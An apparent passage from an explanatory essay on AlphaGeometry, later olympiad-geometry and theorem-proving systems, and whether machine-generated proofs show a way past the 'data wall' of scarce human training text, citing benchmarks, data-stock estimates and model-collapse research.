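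Nobody seems to have published the control itself. Zhu and colleagues come closest, because they tried both kinds of suggestion on their own engine. They had to write their own version of HAGeo's method, since they found that its code was not public. The results were:

| Source of added points | IMO-AG-30 | 95 IMO problems | 404 of the 409 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style sampling, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
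| Model trained on text | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Model trained on text and diagrams | 29 | 63 | 278 |

The text model, the one most like AlphaGeometry's, ties with the sampling method on both larger sets. With diagrams added, the model leads by four problems on one set and eight on the other. Zhu and colleagues warn that the budgets are not directly comparable, because one counts engine runs and the other the model's suggestions. The sampling method also looks for special points, so it is a stronger baseline than pure chance.

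In the same experiments, HAGeo-style sampling also worked with an engine other than Duan and colleagues' own. The engine from AlphaGeometry2 solved 25 of the 30 problems with this sampling, up from 15 with no added points. AlphaGeometry's model did help its original engine, but a program with a faster engine can match AlphaGeometry's score without learning from synthetic proofs.

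## Whether the result shows a way past the data wall

AlphaGeometry's language model learned to suggest points by training on proofs that a program had written. Developers of general language models would like to do something similar, because they expect to run short of human writing to train on.

### When human text runs short

Language models have improved partly because each generation trains on more text than the last, most of it from the internet. The "data wall" is the point at which new human-written text becomes too scarce for this to continue. Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM* describes it as a barrier that slows development and increases costs.

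In *Will we run out of data* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated when AI developers will reach the data wall. They put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words.) They expected, with 80% confidence, that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

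The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers train their models. Small models are cheaper to run, so companies often "overtrain" them, using more text than would be optimal for a given amount of computing. The stock lasts until 2027 if they overtrain by a factor of five, but was due to run out in 2025 if they overtrain by a factor of 100.

Estimates like these can change a lot. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. It raised the figure after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times with little loss.

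The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) puts the figure at about 10 trillion tokens and adds that models already train on datasets approaching this size. The two estimates differ thirtyfold, probably because they use different standards of quality and treat repeated text differently. Developers are close to the data wall now if the lower estimate is right, but they may have several years left if the higher one is.

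Progress would continue for a while after developers ran out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that by making models larger on a fixed stock of text, developers could gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more computing before the benefit levelled off. They think developers will need something new after 2030, such as synthetic data, and they expect the effort to succeed because so much money will go into it. But they write that synthetic data has reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains like mathematics and coding.

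### The argument from AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry seems to offer a way past the wall. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Geometry had almost no human proofs in a form that a program could check.
2. A model trained only on machine-made proofs brought a solver close to the average gold medallist.
3. So machine-made data can replace human data in a field that lacks it.
4. General language models will soon lack human data too, so machine-made data can keep them improving.

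Kahn went as far as the third step when he wrote in Fortune that the result was "yet another indication" that synthetic data works in fields where a shortage of data had held back deep learning. He also wrote, wrongly, that DeepMind started from olympiad questions and generated similar ones. Trinh and colleagues used no human problems as starting points. The mistake matters because a program that only varied human problems would still depend on people for its ideas.

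Trinh and colleagues are more careful, offering their method as a "general guiding framework" only for mathematical domains with the same scarcity of data. In DeepMind's announcement, Trinh and Luong were vaguer and more ambitious, hoping that the released code and other work on synthetic data would open up "new possibilities across mathematics, science, and AI". Six months later, when Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaGeometry2 and AlphaProof, it still named training data as one of the limits on AI in general mathematics.

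None of these texts includes the fourth step. Villalobos and colleagues, who write about the data wall, don't mention AlphaGeometry in their summary. Readers therefore have to assemble the full argument from separate pieces, and its strength depends on the link between them.

The first step is well supported. The second is weaker because random points with a faster engine reach the same score, although AlphaGeometry's model did help its own engine. The last two steps have larger problems.

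### What the method needs

Trinh and colleagues list four things that another field would need before anyone could copy their method there:

- a formal implementation of the field's objects and definitions
- a sampler that produces random premises
- a symbolic engine that works with those definitions
- a traceback procedure for that engine

Some other parts of mathematics look promising. Trinh and colleagues compare a geometry proof line by line with a proof of an inequality, Problem 2 of the 1964 olympiad. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the task is to show that

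a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

A standard solution introduces three new positive numbers x, y and z, chosen so that a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. Multiplying everything out and cancelling then leaves

6xyz ≤ x²y + x²z + y²x + y²z + z²x + z²y.

This is true because the average of six positive numbers is never less than the sixth root of their product, which here is xyz. The new variables serve the same purpose as an auxiliary point, and after they are introduced, the rest of the proof is routine algebra. A program could in principle generate many such problems, hide the substitutions, and train a model to find them.

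The method is harder to extend to combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Trinh and colleagues say its formal definitions are still immature, which makes it hard to sample premises. In any new field, experts also have to build the deduction engine and the traceback procedure.

Ordinary prose, such as a historian's account of why a war began, meets none of the four requirements. Nobody has a complete formal definition of an alliance or a provocation. Premises drawn at random would describe a war that never happened, and no set of rules derives the war's causes from a list of events.

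A deeper difference is that the theorems of geometry follow from its rules, so a computer can produce new true ones without observing anything. Much of what language models learn from text, such as the date of a treaty or the side effects of a drug, doesn't follow from any rules, so somebody has to find it out and write it down.

Even in geometry, the computer generated the training data from knowledge that people had condensed into rules. The engine's geometric rules build on a deductive database that Chou and colleagues published in 2000, and people also wrote the list of constructions and designed the formal language.

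The fourth step also equates two different shortages. AlphaGeometry's network began with no knowledge of geometry, so it could learn something from almost any correct proof. A general model at the data wall has already trained on most of what people have published, so extra data helps only if it contains something the model can't learn well from existing text.

The amounts of data also differ greatly. More than 90% of AlphaGeometry's training sequences are under 200 tokens long, and the limit is 1,024, so the 100 million proofs come to less than 30 billion tokens. That is about a ten-thousandth of the stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimate.

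### How much data the later systems used

If synthetic data worked simply as a substitute for missing text, later geometry systems should have improved roughly in line with how much of it they had. They did not:

| System | Geometry training examples | Model before this training | Solved, of 30 | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million | Untrained | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | About 300 million | Several models, some untrained and some already trained on mathematics | 30 | 42 |
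| TongGeometry | Drawn from 6.7 billion generated problems | Existing language models | 30 | – |
| InternGeometry | 13,000 | General model, 32 billion parameters | – | 44 |
| Euclid-Omni | 100,000 | Mathematics model, 7 billion parameters | 22 | – |

AlphaGeometry2 trained on three times as many examples as its predecessor and solved 15 more of the 50 problems. The extra data explains only part of this gain, because Chervonyi and colleagues also extended the formal language to cover 44 of the problems instead of about 33. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of those 44, so at least nine of its 15 extra solutions were to problems that the original language could not express.

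One of AlphaGeometry2's models also learned most of what it needed early in training. After 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, it solved 27 of the 50 problems, as many as the fully trained AlphaGeometry. The new engine by itself, with no added points, solves 16. Later improvements, including the rest of the training and a more elaborate search in which several models share their results, added another 15 problems.

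AlphaGeometry2's training examples were also more complex, with random figures up to twice as large and proofs up to ten times as long. Half of the proofs contained auxiliary constructions, compared with 9% in the original set. Chervonyi and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so we can't tell from their results whether harder examples helped more than additional ones.

InternGeometry gives better evidence on that point. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a general language model on 7,000 existing problems that they had put into formal language, along with solutions. It then solved 22 of the 50 problems. Next they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to a correct proof, on 6,000 synthetic problems that got harder as the model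 improved. This doubled the score to 44.

When trained on only easy problems, with the same number of problems and training steps, the model solved 29. With only hard problems it solved 24, because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. With the original mixture in random order it solved 38. A few thousand well-chosen problems were therefore far more useful for training than the same number of badly chosen ones.

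Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their 13,000 examples are 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's data. This comparison leaves out the text on which the 32-billion-parameter model had already trained, and from which it learned to reason in ordinary language. InternGeometry needed less synthetic data because it relied on more human data, which is the kind that people worried about the data wall expect to run short.

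InternGeometry also used a lot of computing per problem, with up to 256 attempts of 200 steps each. The training data of a model trained on web text may include published solutions to old olympiad problems, a concern that Trinh and colleagues raised about GPT-4. However, InternGeometry also solved the 2025 geometry problem, whose solution is less likely to have been in its training data.

TongGeometry used human problems in another way, drawing statistics from 196 olympiad problems to steer the program that generated new figures (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026). In 30 days on about 10,000 processor cores, the program produced 6.7 billion problems that need auxiliary constructions. One of these problems appeared in a Chinese qualifying competition, and two made the shortlist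 for an American olympiad.

TongGeometry's engine alone solved 18 of the 30 test problems. On a second test, the full system solved 183 of 225 problems, against 102 for AlphaGeometry. But Zhang and colleagues drew that test from the same pool of olympiad problems that had guided the generator. The generated training set contained none of the 225, but the test favours a system tuned to their style. Guiding the generator with olympiad problems doesn't seem to be essential, since AlphaGeometry2 also solved all 30 and its generator used only random figures.

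Li and colleagues report that Euclid-Omni, the smallest of these efforts after InternGeometry, solved 223 of the 231 problems in the easier set, close to AlphaGeometry's 228. But their engine solves 207 without any model.

By July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad itself. Earlier general models without special geometry training did very badly in some of these papers. OpenAI's o1, for example, solved none of the 50 problems in the tests by Chervonyi and colleagues, but that result is long out of date. Training a specialised model from scratch on synthetic proofs is no longer the only route to strong results, and the newer route starts from a large body of human text.

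### Machine-made data outside geometry

AlphaProof tests the third step of the argument more broadly, because it works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, DeepMind first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A language model translated about 1 million human-written problems into 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and learned from the results that Lean checked.

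Bad translations did little harm, because a mistranslated statement is still either provable or not, and AlphaProof could practise on it. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and spent days training on them.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On past olympiad problems, AlphaProof's best version solved 75.7% in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics. These results fit Trinh and colleagues' warning about combinatorics, although combinatorics problems may also just be harder.

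So a network can learn from machine-made proofs in several areas of mathematics, which supports the third step. AlphaProof reduced the need for human answers far more than the need for human questions, but people still wrote the text, the first proofs and the original questions.

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof both have a program that checks the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, models can likewise propose solutions and keep the correct ones for training. Li and colleagues gave 1,000 of their generated geometry questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, and it answered 69.6% correctly. If they had used its answers as training data without checking them, nearly a third would have been wrong. When their engine supplied the solutions and Gemini only put them into English, all the solutions remained consistent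 with the correct answers.

For general text, developers often use a more modest kind of synthetic data, made by rewriting web pages. *RePro* (2025) describes a model that does this, with rewards for quality and for staying faithful to the original. Developers normally discard much of the web text they collect, so rewriting can give them more training data from the same pages. But a faithful rewrite adds no new facts, so the method still depends on human text.

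Training on unchecked model output is risky. According to *RePro*, Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degenerate quickly when each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. Later work attributes it to the loss of rare knowledge. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 5,000 texts. There is about a 61% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a new model trained only on those texts could not learn the fact or pass it on.

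*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) cites several replies to this finding, including one with "scaling up with synthesized data requires verification" in its title. AlphaGeometry's model is never trained on its own output, so it is not a counterexample to model collapse. AlphaProof does learn from its own attempts, but Lean rejects false proofs before they can harm training.

Researchers are now exploring whether separate models, trained as verifiers, could do the same for work that no program can check. If they could, the fourth step would be much more plausible. But a verifier for essays or medical advice would have to learn what good work looks like, most likely from human judgments, which are scarcer than human text.
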